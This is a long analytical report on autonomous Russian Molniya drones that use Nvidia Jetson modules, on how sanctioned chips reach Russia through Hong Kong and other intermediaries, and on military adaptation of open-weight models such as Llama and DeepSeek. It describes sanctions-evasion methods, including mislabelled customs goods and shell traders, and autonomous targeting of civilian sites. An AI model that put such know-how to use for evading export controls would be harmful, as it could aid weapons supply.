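In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War still judged that drones with machine learning generally needed an operator to identify the target. The Molniya, which had lock-on software, was one example. By early 2026, according to CSIS, every mass-produced version of the Molniya had this software.

The early Molniya reportedly cost about $300. A Jetson Orin costs several hundred, so the computer can be worth more than the rest of the drone. But Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets. Adding target selection to a drone used in such numbers gives its developers many chances to test the software and leaves Ukraine many wrecks to examine.

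Russia began test flights of AI-guided Molniya drones in May 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, a large city about 14 kilometres from the front, after several months of trials with the V2U, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026). Air defence officials there said that the autonomous drones mostly targeted military recruitment offices and the fuel pumps and propane tanks at gas stations, and that they did not know why.

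On 3 July Beskrestnov described a new version of the Molniya that he had seen, with a camera and a computer but no antenna for a pilot's commands, a combination previously known only from the V2U. "The enemy is using the V2U platform to train its neural network," he wrote. The same day, Костенко (2026) reported in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* that Russia had begun to use the autonomous Molniya on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia. The computer had not yet been identified. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* treated the Nvidia module as speculation and noted that no independent laboratory had confirmed it.

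The strike that killed three civilians came three days later, on 6 July. The drone was flying with about five others and hit an apartment building. The victims, a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48, had been sheltering nearby. Ukrainian specialists later examined the wreckage from this and other attacks and found Jetson Orin modules with unencrypted data. They reported that the data contained terrain images for navigation and code that showed which objects the drone would attack.

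Press reports differ on how the drone's code recognises targets. The Insider describes categories of objects that the system had been trained to recognise, which suggests an object detector with a class list. A report by dev.ua describes "target templates". In template matching, software compares each part of the camera picture with stored pictures of the target and looks for a close fit. This old technique needs no neural network, but it works poorly when the target appears from a new angle or in different light. Journalists may have used "template" loosely. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told the New York Times that the weapon had been trained in simulation to hunt specific objects, which also points to a neural network. Simulated pictures are useful for this training because the software that generates them can record where every object is, so nobody has to mark the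 objects by hand.

Propane tanks are the only class that the press accounts attribute to the code itself. The mentions of fuel pumps and recruitment offices come from officials' observations of where the drones went, and the gas station was only the programmed destination. Nobody has named the network in the Molniya, if there is one, so the YOLOv5 claim applies only to the V2U. Beskrestnov's remark suggests that the two drones share software, but he published no proof.

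### Evidence that the software chose the target

The drones' radio silence is the easiest evidence to check. The wrecks had no antennas, and Ukrainian air defence detected no transmissions from any drone in the group. Fibre-optic drones also send no radio signals, but they carry a large spool of cable that an examiner would be unlikely to miss. It is therefore very likely that nobody was steering the drones when they reached the city.

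A drone without a pilot may not be choosing its own target, however. It can fly to programmed coordinates and crash there, as cruise missiles have done for decades. Such a drone could still use a Jetson, although DroneXL argues otherwise. The module also compared the camera's view with stored terrain images, which a drone flying to fixed coordinates through satellite jamming would need. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* describes the same use of computer vision on the V2U, with a laser rangefinder to measure the drone's height. The antenna and the module together are therefore consistent with either a drone that only navigates by itself or one that also selects its target.

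The recovered code distinguishes a drone that attacks targets on its own from one that only navigates, because a drone that only navigates does not need to recognize propane tanks. If the Ukrainian description of the code is accurate, the builders wrote software to find and attack propane tanks and put it on a drone that no pilot could communicate with. This is much stronger evidence than exists for the V2U or the Monochrome missile, for which investigators have published details of the hardware but little or nothing about the software.

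The code is still evidence about the type of drone more than about the flight that killed three people. The drone hit a wall before it reached the gas station, and without a log, nobody can tell whether the software had already picked a tank or was still following its programmed route. The crash doesn't settle this, since a drone in either mode could fail to detect a building in its way. DroneXL calls the code "proof of what the hardware was doing", but even DroneXL writes that the target was "most likely" the propane tanks.

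It is also not certain which drone the files came from. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators read modules both from this attack and from test drones that had landed intact. Meduza also describes the module in the drone that struck the city as unencrypted, but notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones, which had failed to explode. If the code came only from those two, it is evidence about the fatal drone as long as that drone ran the same version. This is reasonable to assume for drones launched in the same weeks, but less safe during a test programme. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes to fix them, which means changing the software.

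A drone's behaviour is weaker evidence. Regina Kharchenko, the city's acting mayor, said that Russian drones hit gas stations 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July, but nobody has published how many of these drones were autonomous, and a pilot can also aim at a gas station. Flight paths have sometimes helped show that a person was in control. After the Lancet's maker released footage of a strike on a fast-moving Ukrainian naval drone, Ukrainian specialists who studied it told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked more like those of a human pilot than of onboard software. A similar study of the Molniya would need footage of drones changing course toward one object among several, ideally with the stored route for comparison.

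Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, told the New York Times that the July strike was the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. She had written in her April report that Russia kept using the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Both statements can be true if the V2U cases don't count as documented, since nobody has published an account of its target-selection code like the one for the Molniya.

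Outsiders have confirmed the hardware, since reporters photographed the modules and Nvidia recognised them. But the public knows what the drives contain only from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. They have good reasons to withhold some of the contents. Publishing a complete model would show Russia which version Ukraine had captured and give a working targeting program to anyone who wanted one, and Ukraine may want to use the model's weaknesses to build decoys. Ukraine could still publish a hash of the drives or let an outside laboratory examine a copy in confidence. No outside laboratory has reported examining a copy, and until one does, nobody outside Ukraine's investigation can check the class list or compare the Molniya's model with the V2U's.

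## How the computers reach weapon makers

The files on a recovered drone's drive can show what its builders wanted to hit, but an investigator needs trade records to find out who sold them the computer. Companies and customs officers create these records at only some of the points between Nvidia and a Russian workshop, and in 2025 the most informative records stopped covering electronics.

### From distributor to importer

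Nvidia supplies Jetson modules largely through authorised distributors, companies that have a contract to sell its products. The distributor's invoice identifies the customer and may list serial numbers. That customer may be a university, a shop, a robot maker, or a company that builds the module into its own industrial computers. Later sales are less well documented. A shop may keep only a record of the card payment, and someone who resells the module online may keep no record.

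Official records resume when the module crosses a border. The sender, or consignor, files an export declaration, and the receiver, or consignee, files an import declaration in the destination country. For goods bound for Russia, the consignor is often a trading company in Hong Kong, whose government enforces only United Nations sanctions. The UN has no sanctions on Russia, which can veto them. *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2026), by the Ukrainian research group StateWatch, argues that this policy enables illicit trade.

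Registering a company in Hong Kong is also easy. When Reuters reporters visited the addresses of consignors there in 2024, they found shuttered offices. One firm that had shipped French semiconductors to Russia listed its address as a mouldy room where hundreds of letters from the city's companies registry had piled up. Traders like these can also change customers quickly. Tom's Hardware's *$4 billion in restricted US chips flowed to Russia* describes three companies at one Hong Kong address that sent $15 million worth of chips to Russian buyers. After the US Treasury sanctioned one of the buyers in July 2023, it took only a few months for most of the shipments to go to two other Russian companies.

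The import declaration shows who received the goods in Russia, but outsiders usually can't trace them any further. The importer sells the module to a Russian customer, and only their invoices and bank records document the sale. That importer may supply a weapon builder, a factory that makes lifts, or both. Trade data can therefore identify large importers without showing where the goods went next. For example, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia* examined the top fifty importers, which together brought in more than $677 million worth of goods.

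### Nvidia goods in the 2023 records

An import declaration contains a tariff code, a description of the goods, their value, the consignor and consignee, and usually the maker. Tariff codes classify goods, and nearly all countries use the same first six digits. The codes are too broad to identify a Jetson, since one six-digit code covers processor chips for both washing machines and data centres. To find Nvidia products, an analyst has to search the descriptions and makers in individual declarations, because national totals don't include them.

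Russia does not publish these declarations, but researchers have obtained copies unofficially. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that studies illicit networks, had records for the last months of 2023. Reuters reported on them in July 2024, and The Standard reprinted the article as *Illicit chip flows to Russia seen slowing*. Between August and December 2023, more than 200 companies registered in Hong Kong shipped nearly $2 billion of goods to Russian buyers. About $750 million of this was "common high priority" items, the goods that Western governments consider most useful to Russian weapon makers.

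In the same five months, Hong Kong consignors shipped $17.6 million in Nvidia goods into Russia. Traders had bought and sold these goods in China, Taiwan, Turkey, Thailand, Serbia, the United Arab Emirates and other countries. Some of the consignments were Jetson TX2 systems, the type of computer Ukraine had found in the Lancet drone.

Two of the shipments, worth $1.58 million and $1.21 million, went from Malachor Electronics to a Moscow company called Lotos. Malachor used a secretarial address in Hong Kong's business district, and Reuters could not reach its director. Reuters did not describe the contents of the two shipments, but $1.58 million would buy a commercial quantity of either Jetsons (about 3,000 at $500 each) or data-centre processors (about 50 at $30,000 each).

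The records show that Jetsons were still reaching Russia through Hong Kong more than a year after the invasion. Specialists dismantled the Lancet drone in March 2023, five months before the period that the reported records cover, so the records do not show how it got its TX2 computer.

### Missing and misleading declarations

False descriptions of goods are the simplest problem for this kind of research. *Geraniums in Bloom* (2026), by the investigative group Nordsint, documents antennas in Shahed wreckage that were labeled as being for "grain combine harvesters". They had the same product prefix as antennas made by the Chinese manufacturer Harxon. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine sanctions Russia's international AI drone networks*, Chinese firms disguised drone engines as refrigeration equipment. A search for drone antennas or engines would miss both. An analyst may still find such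 goods by looking at who received them, for example if a company with no farms keeps importing harvester parts.

The seller's name can mislead too. A Chinese vendor of fibre-optic cable sent Nordsint identical invoices with the stamps of two companies, and said both had the same owner. Nordsint's *Gone Fishing* (2026) reports that neither Nordsint nor The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet that worked on the story with it, could confirm the shared ownership. One of the two companies did not appear in Russian customs records for 2024 and 2025. It may never have shipped anything to Russia, or its goods may have travelled under another company's name.

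A second-hand sale within one country creates no customs record. Russia is in a customs union with several neighbours, including Kazakhstan and Belarus, so goods that enter one of them can go on to Russia without clearing customs again.

Exporters' and importers' totals disagree even where both keep records. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* compared other countries' reported exports of integrated circuits and similar top-priority items with Russia's own import records. Exporters reported sending Russia two to three times less in 2022 and 2023 than before the invasion, but Russian records show that imports rose clearly after March 2022 and that most came from Hong Kong and China.

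Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) found in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a Kyiv School of Economics study, that the value of Russia's imports of high priority goods had fallen by more than half for an extended period. They used exporters' figures, which they acknowledge undercount the trade, especially from China and Hong Kong. Exporting countries have a reason to hide such sales from Western governments. Russian records for 2022 and 2023 were probably more complete, but they may exaggerate the number of chips, because the value of imports also rises when smugglers charge more. The fall is therefore probably smaller than the Kyiv figure, and the number of chips may not have fallen at all, which matters for judging whether export controls work.

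### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The best source, Russian customs data, has since stopped covering chips. The Insider's *Covering their trail* (2025) found that the data for 2025 contained nothing in about 180 categories of goods, including integrated circuits, computer equipment and video cameras. Companies that specialised in chips vanished from the records, which would not have happened if they had merely declared their chips as other goods. Tax data gave no sign that these companies had closed or shrunk much. The Insider concluded that the authorities had stopped saving these declarations in the central database to protect suppliers from sanctions.

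A search for "Jetson" in the 2025 data would therefore probably find nothing, even if many modules had arrived. The same gap weakens the evidence about the Chinese cable seller, because the seller's absence from the 2025 records could be due to missing data.

For 2025, researchers must rely mostly on exporters' national statistics, which show routes but not brands. Risinger and colleagues put China's share of reported high-priority exports to Russia at about 75 percent, while direct exports from the countries that impose controls have almost disappeared. Hong Kong is the largest source of integrated circuits, though it sends less than the Netherlands alone did before the invasion. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5 percent of Russia's high-priority imports in 2023, does not report these statistics, and Kazakhstan's figures end in February 2024.

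StateWatch counted 55 Hong Kong companies that sent Russia at least $55 million of sanctioned critical goods between 2024 and February 2025. That is about $4 million a month, compared with $150 million a month in the C4ADS records for late 2023. Trade is unlikely to have fallen by 97 percent, because Hong Kong remains Russia's main source of integrated circuits. The two studies probably counted different companies and goods, and the gap in Russian data covers the last two months of StateWatch's period.

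A smaller decline did happen in early 2024. An American official told Reuters, without sharing the data, that shipments of high-priority goods fell by 28 percent through Hong Kong and 19 percent through mainland China between January and May. In February 2026, ICIJ's *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* reported on a study that found European parts still travelling through "the same small group of repeat Hong Kong intermediaries".

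No later count of Nvidia shipments to Russia seems to exist. C4ADS's latest trade-data work on Nvidia (2026) concerns China. The organization identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

### Modules inside other products

Even a complete set of declarations would miss some Jetsons. For example, the V2U's Jetson module sat on a board from the Chinese company Leetop. If Leetop sold the module and board together, the declaration could truthfully describe a Chinese industrial computer, and a search for Nvidia as the maker would not find it.

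Leetop may not have sold the module and the board together. Ukrainian intelligence called the device a Leetop "minicomputer", which suggests a finished product. CSIS described a module mounted on a Leetop board, but elsewhere called the V2U's computer a Jetson Orin Developer Kit. CSIS may have used that name loosely. If the name is accurate, someone could have bought a kit in a shop and moved its module to the Leetop board, since Nvidia sells developer kits to engineers and hobbyists with its own carrier board attached. In that case Leetop's customer list would help an investigator find the buyer of the board but not the seller of the module.

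Hubina reported that Ukrainian intelligence had identified four companies, two Russian and two Chinese, that helped supply or assemble the V2U's parts. Kohanets names three of them in *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*: Khimevraziya, Shenzhen Hi-Link Electronic and Wavetel Technology. Leetop is not among the three. The press accounts do not specify what each company supplied or which ones assembled anything, and none connects the three to the Jetson. A company on the list may have sold only a relay or a power supply.

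The drone's modem shows the same problem on the Russian side. It had a Russian label, but Ukrainian specialists found that its components were Chinese. A Russian company may have assembled it from imported parts or only put its name on it. An investigator who trusted the label would look for a Russian factory, and customs records might list only modem parts, or nothing recognizable as a modem.

Western chips also reach Russia inside finished drone parts. Kharon's *Russians Imported Millions in Chinese Drone Parts That Use Western Chips* studied the Chinese drone brand Tarot-RC. In December 2022 the company announced that dealers could not sell its products to Russia or Ukraine, but trade records show shipments to Russian buyers, both through intermediaries and directly from a Chinese company in Wenzhou. An American or European chipmaker would have little chance of noticing these shipments,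 because its customer was a manufacturer in China.

The same can happen with complete drones. The Moscow Times' *China Exporting Drones to Russia Via Thailand* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Russia imported $125 million worth of drones from Thailand in the first eleven months of 2025, eight times as much as a year earlier and 88 percent of Thailand's drone exports. In the same period, China shipped $186 million worth of drones to Thailand, nearly all the drones Thailand imported. The totals strongly suggest that Thailand is passing on Chinese drones, though only serial numbers or shipping papers could prove it for a particular drone.

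### Servers through India

India's role in supplying Nvidia products mostly involves servers. According to CSIS, press reports in 2024 described India as Russia's second-largest supplier of restricted technology after China, with shipments that included servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips. Some shipments passed through pharmaceutical companies. India has not joined the Western sanctions, so these exports were legal under Indian law, although the United States has sanctioned some of the Indian firms involved.

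A server is far too heavy for a small drone, but Russian developers could use one to train an object detector that runs on a Jetson aboard the drone, or to run large language models at a headquarters. They could equally use it for civilian research, and nobody has traced a model found in a wreck back to one of these servers.

India's exports to Russia also fell sharply after American pressure. In 2023, Russia bought between $1 million and $10 million a month of one group of high priority goods from India. The group includes electronic components, navigation equipment and digital cameras. Purchases reached $137 million in August 2024 and fell to $7 million in September. The US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks in July about handling such payments. Orders already under way would take weeks to arrive, so the warning could have caused the fall despite the delay. Risinger and colleagues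 treat the fall as a sign of how powerful such threats are, but also mention efforts by Russia and India to balance their trade. Their data do not show how much of the trade, if any, was in servers.

### Nvidia's position on resale

Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022. It markets Jetsons as civilian products for robots and computer vision, and requires its customers to obey American law. When Reuters asked about the Jetson TX2 shipments in 2024, its spokesperson John Rizzo said that second-hand Jetsons were available through many channels and that "we cannot track products after they are sold". Nvidia repeated this in 2026, when The New York Times asked about the modules from the Molniya drones.

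The customs records support part of this. The consignors were Hong Kong traders, and Reuters reported no direct sale by Nvidia. But second-hand sales are a poor explanation for shipments worth more than a million dollars or for the nearly new module in the Monochrome missile. Unused stock resold by a distributor's customer is a better explanation. The claim that Nvidia cannot track a module is true only after the first sale, since its records and the distributor's should link a serial number to a buyer.

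Most published criticism targets governments. Samuel Bickett, a human rights lawyer who co-authored the Hong Kong study, told ICIJ that Ukraine's allies had failed to coordinate on which suppliers to sanction and moved too slowly against the intermediaries. The American official who spoke to Reuters attributed the decline in 2024 to enforcement and talks with companies whose products were turning up on the battlefield.

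Distributors could record the serial numbers sold to each customer, so that investigators could quickly trace a module found in a wreck to a buyer. They could also check whether a new customer has a real office, and ask companies that order hundreds of modules what they do with them. Such checks would do little to stop a workshop that needs a few dozen modules for tests. But Russia launches Molniya drones by the thousand, and putting a Jetson in each would require large, regular orders, which a careful distributor would have a fair chance of noticing.

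### Chinese routes and Chinese makers

Ukrainian authorities estimated in 2024 that about 60 percent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive via China, according to The Insider. This is compatible with the share of under 9 percent that CSIS attributes to Chinese makers, because CSIS counts a Jetson as American even if a Hong Kong trader sold it. The 60 percent also covers motors and other parts that CSIS leaves out. If both figures covered the same parts, about half of all the parts would be non-Chinese products that passed through China, but the true share may be quite different.

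The factory's location can differ from both. StateWatch's *At least $200M worth of microchips, military and dual-use equipment reached Russia* found more than 7,600 shipments of products from STMicroelectronics, a chipmaker based in Switzerland, that went to Russia through Hong Kong between March 2022 and February 2024. The products were worth $80.2 million, and the company had made most of them in Malaysia, China and Morocco. CSIS would count a chip from these shipments as Swiss, a customs form might list its origin as Malaysia, and the Ukrainian estimate would include it among parts that came via China.

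## How downloadable models become military software

Open-weight models, unlike computing modules, leave no customs records, so researchers tracing which armies use which models depend mostly on what the users publish about themselves.

### From download to deployment

The documented military projects nearly all start from a model that someone else trained. Downloading the model leaves almost no public trace, but fine-tuning it often leaves one because academics write papers about it. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, surveyed Chinese papers for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. The Chinese researchers found Meta's Llama too general for military subjects and weak in Chinese, so they fine-tuned it on military dialogues, documents and feedback from soldiers.

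A common way to adapt a model is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of extra ones. A model's weights are stored in large tables called matrices. Suppose one of them, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The developer trains two smaller matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and the adapted model uses W + BA. Together A and B have 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many as W. If the developer keeps A and B in a separate file, the original weights stay unchanged, and an investigator could match those weights exactly to a public release. Adding BA to W changes the weights, so they no longer match exactly.

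Developers then shrink the model if it has to run on a small computer. A model with 13 billion weights takes up 26 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 6.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The 4-bit version fits in the memory of the 16-gigabyte Jetson Orin NX, though it loses some accuracy. Outsiders rarely learn about this step unless they recover the shrunken file.

The last stage is integration with other software, which gives the model its military task. A developer may connect a language model to a program that searches a headquarters' documents and passes the relevant ones to the model, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. Armies often hire companies to do the integration, so the work leaves a record in tenders, patents and exhibition brochures.

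### Grading the evidence

Evidence that an army uses a model comes in four grades. A use is self-declared if it rests on the developer's own paper, patent or brochure. It is tendered if an army has published a request to buy it. It is fielded if there is evidence beyond the developer's word that units use the model. It is recovered if investigators have found the model in a weapon.

Brochures are the least reliable evidence. The Russian drone maker Kronshtadt has promoted AI-controlled swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that it ever fielded one. Ukrainian specialists who examined the company's Orion drone found none of the computing hardware that onboard AI normally requires. A tender is better evidence of demand because the buyer has little reason to exaggerate, but the contractor may never deliver.

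These grades measure confidence that an army uses the software, not confidence about which model it contains. Academics usually name their base model because they have to explain their method, but the components of software that soldiers demonstrably use are seldom public.

### ChatBIT

ChatBIT is a Chinese language model for military questions. Its base model is publicly known, but I found no public information on whether anyone ever used ChatBIT itself. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) described it in a journal of China's National University of Defense Technology. Four of the six authors worked at two civilian universities, Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University, and the other two at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.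 The grant they listed came from the Beijing Natural Science Foundation, which suggests a research project more than a military order.

The team collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights. They intended ChatBIT for open-source intelligence, the analysis of public material such as news and social media. In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, the Reuters article that made ChatBIT widely known, Pomfret and Pang (2024) called the base model Llama 2 and dated its release to February 2023. Meta released the original LLaMA that month and Llama 2 in July, so the base was almost certainly the original. The distinction matters because the two models have different licences.

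The press also misreported ChatBIT's best-known figure. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* put ChatBIT at around 90 percent of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4. Pomfret and Pang had written that ChatBIT beat other models that were about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4. Cheung identified the model it beat as Vicuna-13B, another fine-tuned version of LLaMA-13B. The figure is doubtful even for Vicuna, because its developers announced in March 2023 that it reached 90 percent of the quality of ChatGPT, which then ran on a weaker model than GPT-4. They used GPT-4 only to score the answers.

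Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna using BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. ChatBIT scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher, a small gain if the scales run to 100, as they usually do. The researchers concluded that ChatBIT was more accurate and reliable, but word overlap cannot establish that, because an answer can give the wrong date or place in almost the same words as a correct one. Cheung reports one example in which ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not, but the researchers chose the example themselves.

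Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, told Pomfret and Pang that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens, or word fragments, used to train most models. That compares fine-tuning with training from scratch. The Chinese dataset was an ordinary size for fine-tuning, since Vicuna's developers used only about 70,000 conversations. Such a dataset can train a model to answer in military vocabulary and style, but it adds few facts.

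The researchers wrote that they would explore using ChatBIT for strategic planning and command decisions. They did not say that any unit had adopted it, and neither they nor China's defence ministry answered Reuters' questions. The evidence for ChatBIT is therefore self-declared. Meta called any use of its models by the PLA unauthorised.

Another Chinese team, at the state aircraft maker AVIC, used Llama 2 in a simulation of jamming enemy radar, according to Cheung. The model chose the overall settings, while a smaller program, trained by trial and error, made the moment-to-moment decisions. This raised the smaller program's reward score by 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at an institute of the state arms company Norinco proposed using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in exercises. If AVIC put only the smaller program into an aircraft, an investigator who examined the aircraft's files would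 find no Llama weights and would have no reason to suspect that Meta's model had helped train the program.

### DeepSeek and Qwen in China

From early 2025, Chinese military developers had a strong domestic alternative in DeepSeek's models. In October 2025 Reuters reported on a review of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records, which found that a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek and one mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's model family. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published the same month, Cheung and Lau (2025) counted dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools. The PLA's portal publishes around 25,000 notices a day, so these are a tiny share of the total, though the portal may not carry classified purchases.

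Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which builds computers around Huawei processors. Cheung and Lau describe its military contracts as being for AI hardware, so the PLA may have bought servers that can run DeepSeek and left the software to others. There is good evidence that parts of the PLA wanted DeepSeek and paid for systems to run it, but little evidence of what they use those systems for.

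Haver (2025) came closer to evidence of use in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future. A Chinese defence contractor claimed to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for open-source intelligence. Haver concluded that the PLA was "likely" using DeepSeek for intelligence work, but warned that companies selling such tools have an incentive to exaggerate. Haver also judged it very likely that Chinese military developers had adapted models from Meta, Alibaba and the Chinese company Zhipu.

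The model name in a tender does not establish whose weights the army received. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models made by distillation, which in this case meant training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. A unit that ordered "DeepSeek" for a small computer may have received one of these, with weights originally from Alibaba or Meta. The twelve-to-one ratio in Reuters' tenders may therefore understate the PLA's use of Qwen.

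Chinese military researchers also disagree about whether DeepSeek's models are small enough for drones. One study that Cheung and Lau cite put DeepSeek at an eighth of GPT-4's size and judged it small enough. Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy objected that R1 was too large for small autonomous platforms. They preferred V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, although it reasoned less well and sometimes produced over-aggressive target assignments. But DeepSeek published R1 and V3 at the same size, about 671 billion weights. Even at 4 bits per weight, either model would need about 335 gigabytes of memory, some twenty times what the largest Orin NX has. A small drone described as running DeepSeek must therefore carry one of the small derivatives or send its queries to a computer elsewhere, over a link that jamming can block.

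Reuters reported that in February 2025 Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. Communist Party officials promoted it as powered by DeepSeek, whose R1 model had come out only weeks earlier, leaving little time for deep integration. A large language model is also too slow to steer a vehicle at that speed. The P60's developers more plausibly used DeepSeek's model to interpret orders or plan tasks. Norinco and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters, so the model's use in the P60 is self-declared and its purpose unknown.

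Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. That gives the human planners about 17 seconds per scenario, far too little time to weigh terrain and troop positions, so the comparison cannot be with careful human planning. The researchers also did not say in their summary how good the assessments were. Beihang University filed a patent for using DeepSeek to improve the decisions of drone swarms that target small aircraft. Reuters pointed out that a patent does not show that anyone has built the system.

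In a more recent joint report, dated 20 November, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party devoted an annex to Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force.

### The systems behind the Russian finding

CSIS concluded in April 2026 that Russian developers build applications for government and military use on Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and the French model Mistral, but it named no application in stating this. Its companion study from February, *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, describes Russian military software, but none of the systems it covers has a known link to any of the four models.

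The best-established system is Glaz/Groza, which Russian drone crews and artillery units had widely adopted by August 2025. A drone operator marks a target on the screen, Glaz works out its coordinates from the drone's flight data, and Groza calculates how to aim the guns from stored firing tables. The system has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes. None of these steps requires a language model or even a neural network. Svod, a system that gives commanders a shared picture of the battlefield, was due to begin trials with units in autumn 2025. Asia Times reported that its developers had adapted Mistral and Llama to process written intelligence. CSIS examined Svod at length but did not link it to either model, and wrote that it was unclear whether Svod was a new design or a reworking of older projects.

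The list of models seems to come from the civilian job market. CSIS found that by mid-2025 large Russian companies relied on the domestic models GigaChat and YandexGPT, while startups and research groups chose Mistral, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Saiga, a Russian family of fine-tuned open models. CSIS predicted that the military "will likely pull from the same civilian stack". The summary of the February study goes further and describes developers who already adapt such models for military use. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote both studies, followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and may have seen projects there that the studies do not describe. But Russian military specialists rated text-processing AI at 1 to 3 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, and no certified tool of this kind was in operational use. It is therefore reasonable to expect that the Russian military will use open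 language models, but no such system has been documented.

Later cases may be hard to recognise. In November 2025 President Vladimir Putin insisted that defence and the security services rely only on AI developed in Russia. This gives a contractor who fine-tunes Qwen a reason to sell the result under a Russian name.

### Detectors that guide weapons

All the models named so far are language models, and their main users would be staff officers and analysts. A person normally has a chance to catch a mistake in a summary or suggested plan before it causes harm, although a hurried officer may not check. When a detector steers a drone without a radio link, its mistakes directly affect where the drone aims. Detectors are also more mature. The Russian specialists who gave text AI such low marks rated computer vision between 6 and 9.

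Detectors are also the only downloadable models found in recovered weapons, in the Molniya and, less certainly, the V2U. No language model has been found in one.

Some Russian detectors may not be based on models downloaded from abroad. A state aviation research centre developed Platform-GNS, a program that lets engineers prepare images and train and test neural networks without writing code. Defence companies and military organisations get it free. One version, Avtomat, is designed to recognise ground targets from the air. Its users can export their detectors to ONNX, a file format that works on many kinds of hardware, so a detector trained with it could run on a Russian processor or a Jetson. Users could also start from an open model, so evidence that a developer used Platform-GNS would not establish the model's origin.

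The origin of the Lancet's software is equally hard to trace. A Lancet operator told an interviewer about an AI function called "Ira" that takes over in the last phase of an attack. CSIS searched for the name and found IRRA, which the Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, sells for spotting faults and fires from civilian drones. CSIS inferred that both use the same software. The similar names and shared maker make this plausible, but nobody has published the code or identified a base model.

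Recent training images may matter more than the choice of base model. In mid-2025 Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, ordered a database of drone strikes. The database stores footage with an identification number for each pilot, and the military uses it to train AI models. Kronshtadt sells Mushtra-E, a system that retrains detectors on images from a customer's own drones and loads the new version back onto them. If units adopt such systems, two drones of the same type could run detectors with different model weights within weeks, and a detector recovered from one wreck would be a less reliable guide to the detector in the next.

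Ukrainian developers also take publicly available vision models, retrain them on footage from the front and load them onto drones, according to Bondar's 2025 CSIS study of Ukraine's autonomous weapons. Ukraine has fielded machine-vision drones in large numbers, but their makers seldom disclose which model they started from. Since engineers on both sides can download the same detector, finding a public base model in a wrecked drone does not identify the army that launched the drone. The list of objects the detector was trained to find would be a better clue, because Russian and Ukrainian units target different vehicles.

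### American use of Chinese models

RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, noted that the Pentagon had also explored military applications of open models with American technology companies. The House report of November 2026 examined three American civilian firms, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor). *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

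The committees were concerned about dependence and security, and none of the three companies makes weapons. The two Republican chairmen were also arguing for American alternatives, and the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) announced the findings in campaign language. But their point that models are hard to trace still holds. They compared the models with the Chinese company Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to replace. Inspectors can find a radio on a mast, but a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". Even with company documents, written answers and briefings, the committees found much of the models' use hard to track, and researchers who study a foreign army have none of these sources.

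The chairmen also accused Chinese developers of making much of their progress through distillation, using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. If that is right, an American product built on one of these Chinese models contains weights trained partly on American outputs. Comparing weights could identify the Chinese release but would probably miss the American contribution.

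## Military use of models hosted by their makers

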